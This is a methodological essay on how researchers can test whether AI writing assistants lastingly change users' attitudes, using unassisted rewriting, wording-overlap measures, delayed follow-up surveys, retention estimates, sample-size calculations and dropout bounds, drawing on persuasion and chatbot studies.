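Another test is to ask people at baseline how certain they are of their attitude, since Bem's self-perception theory predicts larger shifts among those who are unsure. A larger shift in this group would not establish self-perception, because unsure people may also have more to learn from the suggestions and fewer arguments of their own to recall. It would still identify the people an assistant is most likely to influence.

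### Looking for arguments on one side

*Effects of Emotional Role-Playing in Modifying Study Habits and Attitude* (Joseph, 1970) describes an earlier experiment that Irving Janis and Bert King ran in 1954. About a month beforehand, participants estimated how many cinemas would be open and how much meat would be available in three years, and when someone would find a cure for the common cold. Some then argued a case aloud to other people, while the rest received the same material passively. The speakers' estimates of cinemas and meat changed significantly more. On the common cold, both groups' estimates changed about equally, though among people whose estimates changed, those who had spoken tended to become more confident. All three questions were about beliefs rather than attitudes, so the experiment doesn't show that the speakers came to like or dislike anything.

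Janis and King also found that people who improvised a speech changed their opinions more than people who read out a prepared one and concentrated on their delivery. They thought this was because the improvisers had mentally rehearsed the case and come up with new arguments for it. Janis and others later called this biased scanning, in which someone who has taken on a position temporarily looks for arguments that support it and neglects the rest. If that is right, just pressing Tab to accept a suggested sentence should change a writer's opinion less than accepting it and then thinking of a cousin whose experience supports it.

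Festinger and Carlsmith checked whether biased scanning could explain their result. They secretly recorded what students told the woman. Two raters who didn't know how much each student had been paid then judged how strongly and persuasively he spoke. The $20 group scored slightly higher on every rating, so the $1 group had apparently not tried harder to make the case. But the raters could judge only what the students said, and the students may have thought of other arguments they didn't say.

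People may start to think differently before they write anything. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, told students they would have to write in favour of either general or specialized college education. Before they wrote, he had them judge arguments on both sides and state their opinion again. Students who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the arguments for it and rejected the others. Those who expected to oppose their own view accepted about as many arguments from each side. In both of his experiments, with 66 and 50 students, the opinions of students assigned to opposite sides differed by about two points on a 20-point scale.

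Greenwald suspected that demand effects had inflated some of his first results, because he had told students to consider how relevant each argument was to their essay. In the second experiment, he asked only whether each argument was valid. The effect of the assigned side on these judgments fell from about 1.5 standard deviations to about 0.8, while the effect on final opinions was about as large as before. With so few students, the drop could partly be chance. Still, demand may distort one measure much more than another in the same study.

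To test whether the AI matters, researchers can add a group assigned to argue the assistant's side without help. If this group's attitudes shift as much as those of the assistant's users, writing a one-sided text may be enough to explain the shift. If they shift less, people may have discounted what they wrote because they were told to write it, although Vaidis and colleagues' replication suggests that having a choice makes little difference. Researchers should also compare the texts, since people told to argue one side will probably write more one-sided posts than people who only receive suggestions. Greenwald's results also mean that any baseline survey has to come before people learn which side they will argue.

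*Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change* (Sarup, 1981) used similar groups. Some people argued a position, others only received the arguments, and a control group did neither. The study also varied how important the issue was. A study of assistants could do the same, because attitudes on an unfamiliar issue may shift for different reasons than attitudes on the death penalty.

The group that only receives the arguments helps measure the effect of new information. The static list in the 2026 experiment moved attitudes less than inline suggestions did, so information may explain only part of the effect. Researchers could also ask people at baseline which arguments they already know. If the shift comes from new information, suggestions that repeat familiar points should have little effect.

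Researchers can test whether one side's arguments are just easier to recall by asking a random half of participants to list points on both sides before giving their attitude. If the assistant raised answers by 0.40 points among people who didn't make a list and by 0.10 among those who did, much of the shift would depend on which arguments came to mind. Half the control group has to make lists too, because thinking through both sides could change anyone's answer.

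### Defending an answer one never gave

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018) may offer the closest parallel to endorsing an assistant's sentence. It reports a choice-blindness experiment, in which researchers secretly switch a person's choice and see whether the person notices. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people for their opinions on political issues, then secretly reversed some of their answers. They asked some participants only to confirm the altered answers and others to explain them as well.

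Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. They accepted the rest as their own, and those asked to explain these answers often gave reasons for them. When the researchers later asked about the same issues again, attitudes had moved towards the altered answers in both groups, but considerably further among people who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people had the same results, and some of the shift remained a week later.

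Self-perception and self-persuasion can both explain why giving reasons increased the effect, but new information from the researchers can't, because the participants supplied the reasons themselves. Janis and King also found that people who improvised changed more than people who only read a text aloud.

Strandberg and colleagues led people to believe that the altered answers were their own, whereas someone writing with an assistant can see which words it suggests and can refuse them. She may lose track of who wrote what a few sentences later, particularly if she has edited the text, but she is still misled much less than the participants were. People who use an assistant may therefore change less than the participants did, even if the process is the same.

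Researchers could adapt the method by having the program pause writers after they accept a suggestion and randomly ask them either to check its spelling or to add a sentence explaining it. Because the assignment is random, a larger shift among those who explain would mean that giving reasons contributed to the effect.

### New questions and costly choices

Someone who circles 4 because it matches her post may answer differently when the question looks less like the post. After she has written that tests are fair, researchers could ask whether her state should spend more on them, or whether a college should ignore an applicant's scores. If her answers shift only on questions that resemble the post, she may be repeating what she wrote. But a real change in attitude needn't affect every related question, because someone can come to favour tests and still think they cost too much. Researchers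 should therefore choose new questions that supporters and opponents in the control group answer differently.

People can also give a survey answer without having to act on it, and researchers have long worried about how well such answers predict behaviour. In *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change*, Festinger (1964) noted the lack of research on whether people act differently after their opinions change. His experiment with Carlsmith had come slightly closer to behaviour by asking students whether they wanted to take part in a similar study, though saying yes did not commit them to doing so. The $1 group averaged 1.20 and the control group −0.62. That gap was as large as the one for enjoyment, but the answers varied more and the difference was not statistically significant.

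In a study of AI writing assistants, researchers could give participants a $2 bonus and let them keep it or donate some of it to a group that campaigns for or against standardized tests. People are less tempted to please a researcher by giving away money than by circling a number on a survey. Some might still do it, especially if they think the researcher is watching, so the donation should be private and preferably part of a study that seems unrelated. A donation also doesn't show that a change in attitude will last, since someone can give money while the arguments are fresh in her mind and regret it the next day.

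Small attitude changes are hard to detect from donations. Suppose everyone has to donate to one of the two organizations, the choice depends only on attitude, and half the control group chooses the organization that supports tests. An attitude shift of d = 0.2 would raise that share to about 58 percent in the treatment group, and researchers would need about 600 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. In practice, people also choose according to what they have heard about an organization. If attitude and choice correlated at only 0.5, the share would rise to about 54 percent, and the study would need almost 2,500 people per group. A study of 300 people in which survey answers changed but donations didn't would therefore be weak evidence that the shift was superficial.

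### Whether there is a stored attitude to change

These tests seem to assume that people have an attitude, which they report well or badly in surveys. Psychologists and political scientists disagree about that. Russell Fazio, in *Attitudes as Object–Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength* (2007), describes an attitude as a link in memory between a thing and an evaluation of it. When the link is strong, thinking of the thing brings the evaluation to mind quickly and without effort, so researchers can measure the link's strength by how fast people respond.

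John Zaller and Stanley Feldman, in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), argue that most people hold many considerations about an issue, some of which conflict, rather than a single ready answer. They answer a question by averaging the considerations that come to mind. Suppose the woman knows six points in favour of tests, each scored 1, and six against, each scored −1. If two of each normally come to mind, her average is 0. After she writes with the assistant, three points in favour and one against come to mind, so her average is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. Her answer has changed although she knows the same 12 points as before.

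Norbert Schwarz goes further in *Attitude Construction* (2007), arguing that attitudes are evaluations people form on the spot from whatever information is accessible. On this view, the woman's 3 and 4 were each her judgment with certain considerations in mind, so it makes little sense to ask whether her real attitude was 3 when she answered 4.

The best evidence that people construct attitudes when asked is how readily their answers change. Zaller and Feldman found that people often mentioned considerations on both sides of an issue, and that those with more conflicting considerations gave less stable answers from one interview to the next. The best evidence that people store attitudes is that they can evaluate some things almost instantly, which would be surprising if they had to assemble a judgment each time. But Fazio accepts that people may have to work out an answer when the link in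 memory between a thing and their evaluation of it is weak, and Schwarz can explain stable answers by supposing that the same considerations come to mind each time. So neither stable nor unstable answers settle the dispute.

Whether attitudes are stored or constructed affects how researchers interpret a result. Suppose an assistant raises answers by 0.40 points in the post-task survey, 0.35 in a survey presented as a separate study, 0.30 on reworded questions and 0.05 after people have listed arguments on both sides. If attitudes are stored, the last figure suggests that most people's attitudes never changed and that the other surveys picked up a temporary distortion. If people construct attitudes, all four figures are correct, each for its own context. Researchers can then only measure how well the shift holds across contexts and over time, and call it genuine to that degree.

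On the second view, the researcher also has to decide which contexts matter. A voter who hears both sides before she votes will be in a situation like the one where the shift almost disappeared, but someone who writes about schools every day with the same assistant may often be back in the situation where her answer is 4.

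## Having people write again without the assistant

In a survey, the woman answers someone else's question by picking a number. If she writes about standardized tests again without the assistant, she has to decide for herself which points to make and how to word them.

Researchers use unassisted writing for two purposes. They compare assisted texts with those of a control group that never has the assistant to measure how far the assistant moved the text, as in the autocomplete experiments. They also have the assisted group write a second text without the assistant to see how much of that shift remains. The control group has to write a second text too, because people may write differently the second time even if no AI was involved.

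### How to run the second task

The researchers randomly assign half the participants to write the first text with the assistant. They then switch the assistant off and clear the screen so that participants can't reread or copy what they wrote. Everyone then writes a second text on the same issue, but in a different genre or for a different audience. If the first text was a public post about whether schools should use standardized tests, the second could be an email to a friend on the school board who has asked for the participant's opinion.

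If the researchers asked a participant for another post, she could retype the old one from memory. Asking for an email to a friend gives her a reason to write something new. But people adjust what they say to suit their readers, so the instructions shouldn't hint at what the friend thinks. Half of each group can write the email first and the post second, and the other half can do the reverse, in case people express stronger opinions in one genre than the other.

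Raters who don't know which writers had the assistant then score the stance of each second text from −1 to 1. Suppose the first texts average 0.40 in the assisted group and 0.10 in the control group, and the second texts average 0.20 and 0.10. The assistant moved the first texts by 0.30 points, and a third of that, 0.10 points, remained after the suggestions stopped.

A remainder that small is hard to detect. If stance scores vary as much as they did in the 2023 social media experiment, researchers would need about 530 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

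### Measuring the wording separately

The stance score doesn't show whether the assistant's phrases have stuck. To measure that, researchers can take every three-word sequence in a second text and count how many also appeared in the suggestions its writer saw. Some will match by coincidence, since almost anyone writing on this subject might type "standardized tests are". The researchers therefore measure the same overlap in the control group and subtract it:

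wording carry-over = assisted group's overlap with suggestions − control group's overlap with suggestions.

A text of 120 words contains 118 three-word sequences. If 6 percent of them match in the assisted group and 2.5 percent in the control group, the carry-over is 3.5 percentage points, or about four sequences per text. One six-word phrase, such as "the fairest way to compare students", would account for all four.

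The control group saw no suggestions, so researchers need some to compare its texts with. They can have the program generate suggestions for each control writer during the first task and store them without showing them, then compare her second text with the suggestions she would have seen. This is better than using the suggestions that a random assisted writer saw, which would overstate the carry-over. An assistant continues what a person has typed, so its suggestions tend to resemble her own writing. An assisted writer's second text would therefore overlap with her suggestions more than a stranger's would, even if she had ignored them all.

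### Four possible second texts

The woman's email to the friend on the school board might read in any of these ways:

| | Supports tests, like the assistant | Undecided, as she was before |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's phrase | "Keep them. They're the fairest way to compare students from different schools." | "They may be the fairest way to compare students from different schools, but some parents pay for tutors. I can't decide." |
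| Her own words | "Keep them. An A means something different at every high school, so colleges need a number they can trust." | "I go back and forth. A good score got my cousin into college, but some kids panic in an exam room." |

If the writer uses the assistant's phrase in her email but stays undecided, that is the clearest case of adopting wording without a change of attitude. Supporting tests in her own words is better evidence of an attitude change than supporting them in the assistant's, because she can't just be repeating a sentence. When she uses the assistant's phrase to support tests, she may have been persuaded, or she may be recalling her post. If she is undecided and uses her own words, neither measure shows an effect, though her attitude may still have moved slightly.

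No single email is conclusive, since she might have come to support tests without ever using the assistant. Researchers have to compare how common each kind of text is in the two groups. Suppose they found these percentages, leaving out opponents of tests for simplicity:

| Second text | Had the assistant | Never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's phrases, supports tests | 18 | 3 |
| Assistant's phrases, undecided | 12 | 5 |
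| Own words, supports tests | 32 | 37 |
| Own words, undecided | 38 | 55 |

In total, 30 percent of the assisted group used the assistant's phrases, compared with 8 percent of the control group, and 50 percent supported tests, compared with 40 percent. So the assistant affected both wording and stance. But a researcher who counted only people who supported tests in their own words, taking this as the best evidence of persuasion, would find fewer in the assisted group (32 percent) than in the control group (37 percent) and might conclude that the assistant had persuaded nobody. That share was lower because some people who would have supported tests anyway did so in the assistant's words. It is therefore safer to compare the totals for stance and wording than any single row.

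### What can mislead

A person writing again without the assistant may repeat her first text from memory. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had 54 people write essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. After the first session, none of the 18 ChatGPT users could correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, while 16 of the 18 who had worked without tools could. By the third session, six of the ChatGPT users still couldn't. This suggests that people may remember little of an essay that AI wrote for them. But many of those participants had pasted in ChatGPT's text, and someone who types most of a post herself will probably remember more of it. Researchers can compare how often her second text repeats phrases she typed herself in the first with how often it repeats the assistant's. If the rates are similar, she is probably remembering the post as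 a whole.

A participant who wrote with the assistant may also want to be consistent with what she argued earlier. People in the control group may feel the same, but no assistant pushed their first texts toward one side of the issue. A wish for consistency can therefore produce a difference in stance between the groups even if nobody's attitude has changed. Presenting the email as part of a separate study should reduce this effect, and so might telling people they are free to disagree with what they wrote before.

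The order of the post-task survey and the email also matters, because a participant may make her second response match her first. Researchers can randomize the order and then check whether each measure gives the same result when it comes first as when it comes second.

Some studies instead have half the participants write with AI and then alone, while the other half do the reverse. Comparing the two groups' unassisted texts would mix the effect of the AI with that of practice, because only the first group would have already written once. Adding a group that writes alone both times avoids this.

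Participants working at home can open a chatbot in another window, and those who have just lost an assistant may be especially tempted to do so. Their supposedly unassisted texts would then contain AI wording and perhaps reflect the chatbot's slant on the issue. Researchers can block pasting and record when participants leave the page, but participants could still retype text from their phones. Asking for spoken replies would make it harder to use a chatbot, at least if participants have to answer immediately.

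Software that scores stance can mistake wording for opinion. If a classifier has learned from the first texts that "the fairest way to compare students" signals support for tests, it may score an undecided email containing that phrase as supportive. If it did this with half of the undecided texts that use the assistant's phrases, measured support in the example above would rise by 6 percentage points in the assisted group and 2.5 in the control group, increasing the apparent effect on stance from 10 points to 13.5. Researchers can check for this by replacing the assistant's phrases with plain paraphrases and scoring the texts again.

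### What persists once the AI is gone

Several experiments have examined what people carry over from working with AI, but they measured wording, ideas or judgements rather than opinions on a public issue. The final session of Kosmyna and colleagues' study comes closest to the procedure described here. Participants first wrote one essay in each of three sessions, with 20 minutes per essay and the same tool each time. Eighteen of them returned for an optional fourth session where, without advance notice, those who had used ChatGPT wrote alone and those who had written alone used ChatGPT. They chose from topics they had already written about.

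Kosmyna and colleagues report that the former ChatGPT users "kept reusing same vocabulary and structure", while people who wrote without tools in the first three sessions did not. But the former ChatGPT users were writing on a topic they had written about before, while the comparison group had a new topic each time. People who write twice about the same topic, such as loyalty, will probably reuse some words. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues recommend adding groups that write on a familiar topic with the same tool as before, which would show how much repetition to expect (*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, 2026).

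The sample was also very small. With 18 people choosing from nine topics, there were on average two final essays per topic, one of which might have been written with ChatGPT. Stanković and colleagues calculated that the full design needed about 159 people for a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They also found contradictory statements in the paper about which group quoted its final essays more accurately. Kosmyna and colleagues say they need more data to draw firm conclusions about the reused vocabulary, and they describe the findings as preliminary on the project's website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*.

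Many of the topics asked for an opinion, such as whether more fortunate people have a greater moral obligation to help others. But none of the listed interview questions asked participants for their own view. Blinded raters could still score the essays for stance, but with so few essays, the estimate would be very imprecise.

People's ideas may also become more alike while they use AI and stay that way after they stop. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues had 61 university students do creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for everyday objects. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on day 1. On days 2 to 6, 31 students used it and 30 worked alone. Everyone then worked without it on day 7 and again about a month later.

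The researchers measured how similar the ideas within each group were, with 1 as the maximum. Similarity was about the same on day 1, at 0.35 in the ChatGPT group and 0.36 in the control group. On day 6, it was 0.53 in the ChatGPT group and 0.38 in the control group. A month later, when both groups listed uses for a sponge without ChatGPT, it was still higher in the ChatGPT group, at 0.39 compared with 0.33. The sponge task was new, so the students couldn't just be repeating ChatGPT's earlier answers.

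That difference is less certain than it looks. The 31 people form 465 pairs, and each person appears in 30 of them. If the significance test treated the pairs as independent, it overstated the evidence. The follow-up was a survey rather than a lab session, so some students may have completed it at home using ChatGPT.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the boost to creativity disappeared without ChatGPT but the similarity persisted. Their tables show two statistically significant differences that still favoured the ChatGPT group, in the usefulness of its solutions on day 7 and the novelty of its ideas a month later. With 11 comparisons across those two occasions, one or both could be due to chance. None of these measures concerns opinions, and students who list the same uses for a sponge can still hold different attitudes.

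The evidence on judgement is stronger. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute ran three experiments with a simulated medical diagnosis task. People who had worked with an AI that made systematic errors kept making the same errors when they did the task without it. Unlike an attitude to standardized tests, a diagnosis has a correct answer, so the participants may just have learned the wrong rule.

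Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, had people judge whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but the AI called about 65 percent of them sad. In each round, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, so they couldn't copy it. Among the 50 people who worked with the AI, the share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9 percent at baseline to 56.3 percent, and reached 61.4 percent in the final block. When another 50 people saw answers from humans instead, their answers did not change significantly.

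This shows that an AI's bias can affect answers people give before they see its advice, but it doesn't show how long the effect lasts, because the AI kept supplying new answers between rounds. A later experiment by Glickman and Sharot removed the AI before the final measurement. One hundred people picked which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, before and after a stage in which some saw AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85 percent of them white men, and others saw abstract patterns. Those who saw the AI-generated pictures then chose white men more often, while the others did not. The task measured beliefs about who is likely to hold the job, so it doesn't show whether participants thought white men ought to hold it.

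### AI-favoured words in speech

People can keep using an AI's words without taking on any view. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues showed this with words that carry no opinion in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each person. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent.

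Someone who picks up the word "mug" from a chatbot hasn't changed her mind about anything, and she probably hasn't noticed the new habit, since only 15 of the 496 participants spotted the pattern in the chatbot's language. Asking writers whether they have picked up an assistant's phrases is therefore unlikely to replace measuring the overlap between their wording and the assistant's. But the experiment tested people only minutes after the game, and political terms are rarely as neutral as "mug". Someone who learns to say "assistance to the poor" instead of "welfare" may also come to think of it more favourably.

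Yakura and colleagues also studied how words that ChatGPT uses unusually often spread through ordinary speech. They analysed 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted conversation, in which speakers can't paste in a chatbot's phrasing. They estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose use had followed a similar path before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared about 44 percent more often than this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release (confidence interval 22 to 63). Across a general sample of podcasts, the increase was only 9 percent.

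Conference talks show a similar trend but provide weaker evidence. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 presentations from machine learning conferences and found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more common in both abstracts and talks. Yakura and colleagues point out that academics often script their talks, so a speaker who uses one of these words may be reading a sentence that ChatGPT wrote, not drawing on her own vocabulary.

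A drop in AI wording needn't mean that attitudes have returned to where they were. In the later podcast data, "delve" had fallen about 15 percent below its expected level in science and technology podcasts by early 2026, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than expected. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began avoiding "delve" once people associated it with AI, and newer models also used it less. A writer might likewise drop a phrase because it sounds like a chatbot and still hold the view she first read in those words.

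The synonym experiment suggests a way to separate wording from stance. Researchers could randomly vary which side an assistant takes and, independently, which of two vocabularies it uses. An assistant that favors tests might call them "the fairest way to compare students" in one version and "the most even-handed way to measure pupils" in the other, and an assistant that opposes them would have two matching versions. When people write again without the assistant, a difference between those who saw the same side in different vocabularies would show that wording had carried over, and a difference between those who saw opposite sides in the same vocabulary would show that stance had carried over.

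## Surveying people again after days or weeks

In a delayed follow-up, researchers measure participants' attitudes again days, weeks or months after the writing session. Without one, they can't tell lasting attitude change from a shift that fades within hours. No published experiment on AI writing assistants seems to have included a delayed follow-up of attitudes to an issue. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reported that the team behind the social media experiment was studying how long the effects last, but the 2026 autocomplete study measured only short-term effects, according to Dolan. The best evidence on persistence comes from studies of people who argued with chatbots.

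### What a later answer can show

If the assisted group still favours standardized tests more than the control group does after a month, the difference is hard to attribute to the assistant's arguments being fresh in people's minds. After weeks of other reading and conversation, those arguments should be no easier to recall than anything else people know about tests.

However, the follow-up question may remind the woman of her post, or she may remember answering 4 last time and answer 4 again. To check for this, researchers can have a random half of each group skip the post-task survey. If the assistant's delayed effect is about as large among those who skipped it, repeating an earlier answer can't explain the effect.

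Persistence is also evidence against demand effects, in which people say what they think the researchers want to hear. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI models and people, including champion debaters, try to change British adults' views on policy in text conversations. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9. The researchers argue that demand effects are hard to reconcile with changes that last for months. This is a good reason to doubt that demand effects explain the remaining 1.9 points, but it is little help in explaining the 11 points that disappeared.

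The loss of those 11 points also doesn't show that the first answers were insincere. The woman may have been convinced on Tuesday and forgotten why by the following month, or a friend who teaches may have talked her out of it. A demand effect would also fade once people had forgotten what the study was about, so decay alone can't distinguish it from a real change of mind that didn't last. Researchers need to run the tests described earlier, such as an apparently unrelated survey, before the shift fades.

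### Choosing the delay and the questions

A follow-up after a day or two shows whether the shift outlasts the session. One after a month or more is better evidence of whether the shift could affect a vote, but more people will have dropped out, and more news in the meantime could also have changed attitudes.

A single follow-up can't show how the shift fades. Suppose 40 percent of it remains after one month. If it keeps shrinking at the same rate, 16 percent will remain after two months and about 6 percent after three. If it fell quickly in the first week and then levelled off, 40 percent might remain at the end of the year. A second follow-up at three months would distinguish these two patterns. But each survey makes people think about the issue again, so researchers may prefer to randomly assign some participants to the one-month survey and others to the three-month survey. Each estimate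 will then rest on fewer people.

The follow-up should repeat the post-task questions on the same scale. Averaging more questions the second time could raise d even if the shift hadn't grown. Researchers can add new questions, but only after the old ones, and they should measure the attitude before reminding anyone of the essay. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), a study of personal goals that AI wrote for people, participants came back two weeks later and wrote down what they remembered of their goals before seeing them again. A study of assisted writing could ask the attitude questions first, then ask participants what they remember of their essays, and then show them the essays.

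The control group has to take every survey on the same schedule. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested whether help from a chatbot or other fact-checking support made people in three countries better at telling true claims from false ones later. In the American sample, every group did better on claims it had already seen in the first survey. Without a control group, the researchers could have mistaken this for a lasting benefit of the chatbot. They found no lasting benefit from any kind of support.

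Participants may also use other AI tools between the surveys. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients had access to a chatbot around a medical visit, and the link stopped working afterwards. Three to six months later, there was suggestive evidence that the chatbot still affected the tests they had. The researchers couldn't tell whether one exposure had changed what patients asked doctors for or whether patients had kept consulting other AI tools.

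A follow-up survey should ask whether people have read, talked or written about the issue since the session, and whether they used AI to do so. Researchers should report how common this later exposure was in each group rather than drop the people who had it. The assistant may have made some people interested enough to look for more on the subject, and dropping them would make the assisted and control groups no longer comparable. If later exposure was much more common in the assisted group, the assistant may still have caused the remaining difference in attitudes between the groups, but partly by leading people to other sources.

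### When to debrief participants

Researchers who use a biased assistant should normally debrief participants afterwards by explaining the bias. If the debriefing comes before the follow-up survey, the survey measures whatever effect remains after people have learned about the bias. A balanced overview of the arguments, like the one offered in the 2023 experiment, could also change opinions, whether or not people felt misled. The immediate debriefing in the 2026 study had no detectable effect, but a debriefing might have a larger effect once people have had time to think it over.

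Debriefing everyone after the last follow-up gives the cleanest measurement, but some people will spend weeks holding a view that came partly from a biased assistant, and they could act on it. That is easier to defend when the topic is standardized tests than when it is a referendum taking place during those weeks. The consent form can say that the researchers will explain some details at the end, and they should also send the explanation to people who skip the follow-up. Delaying the debriefing is feasible, since nearly everyone in the 2023 experiment completed the task containing the explanation.

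If the researchers can recruit enough people, they can randomly assign half to be debriefed on the first day and half after the follow-up survey. Suppose the shift after a month is 0.16 points among people not yet debriefed and 0.05 among those debriefed on the first day. The early debriefing then removed about two thirds of the shift that would have remained. Each half needs its own control group with the same debriefing schedule, since a balanced overview in the debriefing could change the attitudes of people who never saw a suggestion.

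### How much of the shift remains

Researchers often summarize persistence as retention:

retention = delayed effect / immediate effect.

The immediate and later effects are both differences from the control group. If the assistant raised answers by 0.40 points in the post-task survey and by 0.16 a month later, retention is 0.16 / 0.40 = 40 percent. Both effects should be measured in the same people, because if the most easily persuaded participants don't return, their absence will look like decay. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the immediate effects using only the conversations they had followed up.

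Estimates of retention are unstable when the immediate effect is small. A study with 500 people per group might find an immediate effect of d = 0.20 and a delayed effect of d = 0.08, which again gives 40 percent. But the true immediate effect could easily be 0.10 or 0.30, and with a delayed effect of 0.08, retention would then be 80 or 27 percent. The delayed effect is uncertain too. If people's answers on the two occasions correlate at 0.6, the 95 percent confidence interval for retention runs from about −39 to 94 percent, so the shift may have reversed or hardly faded. If the effects were five times as large, at 1.0 and 0.40, the interval would run from about 29 to 50 percent.

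A ratio close to 1 can be just as uncertain. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people for 14 days after a conversation meant to make them more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Retention was 1.02, with no detectable decay. But the immediate effect was only 0.187 points, and the confidence interval for the difference between the immediate and later effects ran from about −0.09 to 0.09, so the effect could have shrunk or grown by about half.

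Chance can also make retention look too low. If researchers run a follow-up only when the immediate effect is large, chance will have inflated that effect in some of the studies they select. Part of that inflation won't recur at the follow-up, so the effect will seem to fade more than it did. Researchers can avoid this by committing to the follow-up before seeing any results. Reporting the delayed effect with its own interval is also more informative than giving the retention ratio alone.

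### How many people a follow-up needs

For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. Detecting an immediate effect of d = 0.2 takes 15.7 / 0.04 ≈ 392 people per group. If 40 percent of the effect remains, the delayed effect is d = 0.08, and detecting it takes about 2,450 people per group. A study planned around the immediate effect, with 392 people per group, would have only a 20 percent chance of detecting the delayed one, so its researchers would probably report that the effect had disappeared even though 40 percent of it remained.

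Adjusting for answers given before the session reduces the sample the study needs. If those answers correlate at 0.8 with answers at the follow-up, adjusting for them by ANCOVA multiplies the required sample by 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which reduces it from 2,450 people per group to about 880. A correlation that high over several weeks probably requires averaging several questions. At a correlation of 0.6, the study needs about 1,570 people per group. The adjustment has to use answers from before the writing task. Post-task answers may predict the follow-up answers better, but they already include the assistant's effect, so adjusting for them would remove much of the effect the researchers want to measure.

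These figures include only people who complete the follow-up. Of the 4,055 people whose attitudes Hackenburg and colleagues tried to change in their 2026 study, 2,782 answered the later survey, a loss of 31 percent. With 30 percent dropout, a study that needs 880 people per group must start with about 1,260. In the 2026 study, only 14 percent of AI's immediate effect remained at the later survey. If an immediate d of 0.2 shrank that much, a study would need about 20,000 people per group without a baseline and 7,200 with one, before allowing for dropout.

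### People who do not come back

Dropout reduces precision, but it is a worse problem when different kinds of people leave each group. For example, opponents of standardized tests may find the assistant's suggestions irritating and ignore the second survey, while opponents in the control group don't have that reason to ignore it. The people who return from the assisted group will then favour tests more than those who return from the control group, even if the assistant changed nobody's mind.

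Dropout can be unequal across groups. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), 11.2 percent of people whose AI tutor had challenged a misconception had dropped out after two months, compared with 20.0 percent of those who had talked to an AI about something neutral and 8.0 percent of those who had read a textbook passage. The people who left had started with beliefs about as strong as those of the people who stayed, which is reassuring, but they may still have reacted differently to the conversation.

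Researchers can calculate how much the missing answers might change the result. The most cautious method is to fill them in with the most extreme possible answers. If 20 percent of each group is missing on a 1-to-5 scale, researchers first compare the groups as if everyone missing from the assisted group had answered 5 and everyone missing from the control group had answered 1, then do the reverse. The two results are 1.6 points apart, which is far too wide for researchers to conclude anything about a shift of 0.16.

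Lee bounds are narrower, but they require assuming that anyone who would return after the neutral conversation would also return after discussing a misconception. The dropout rates in the tutoring study correspond to 111 of 125 people returning after discussing a misconception and 100 of 125 returning after the neutral conversation. The analyst removes the 11 highest scores from the misconception group and compares the two groups, then puts those scores back, removes the 11 lowest and compares again. Apart from sampling error, the true effect for people who would return after either conversation should lie between the two results.

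If scores follow a bell curve, removing those 11 people moves the group's average up or down by about 0.19 standard deviations, which is about as large as the whole attitude shift in the 2023 social media experiment. A gap of nine percentage points in return rates could therefore hide an autocomplete effect completely, even though most people came back. When return rates are equal, there is nothing to trim, but different kinds of people may still have left each group.

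Another check is to assume that people who missed the follow-up survey went back to their original views. Costello, Pennycook and Rand made this assumption about the 14 percent of participants missing from the follow-up in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), and still found that their chatbot had reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 12.7 points out of 100 (interval 9.5 to 15.9). This is a demanding test of persistence, although the missing people could in principle have come to believe the theories more strongly.

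Analysts can also give more weight to returning participants who resemble those who left, for example in age and baseline attitude. This corrects only for characteristics the researchers measured. Hackenburg and colleagues used both weighting and bounds in their 2026 follow-up, and AI remained more persuasive than people with either method.

### What lasts after talking with a chatbot

| | What the conversation changed | Delay | Retained |
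|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | Warmth towards the other party's supporters | 1 week | 21% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Attitudes to British policies | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | About 100% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Attitudes to British policies | 5–10 months | 14% |

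In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), about 1,100 people chatted for five minutes with a bot that either played a supporter of the opposing party or discussed cats and dogs. The political chat made people 9.75 points warmer towards the other side (d = 0.46). On a rank-based measure, the effect fell from 0.39 to 0.08 within a week. The remaining effect was statistically significant but imprecisely estimated, at between 5 and 37 percent of the immediate effect, ignoring any error in the latter.

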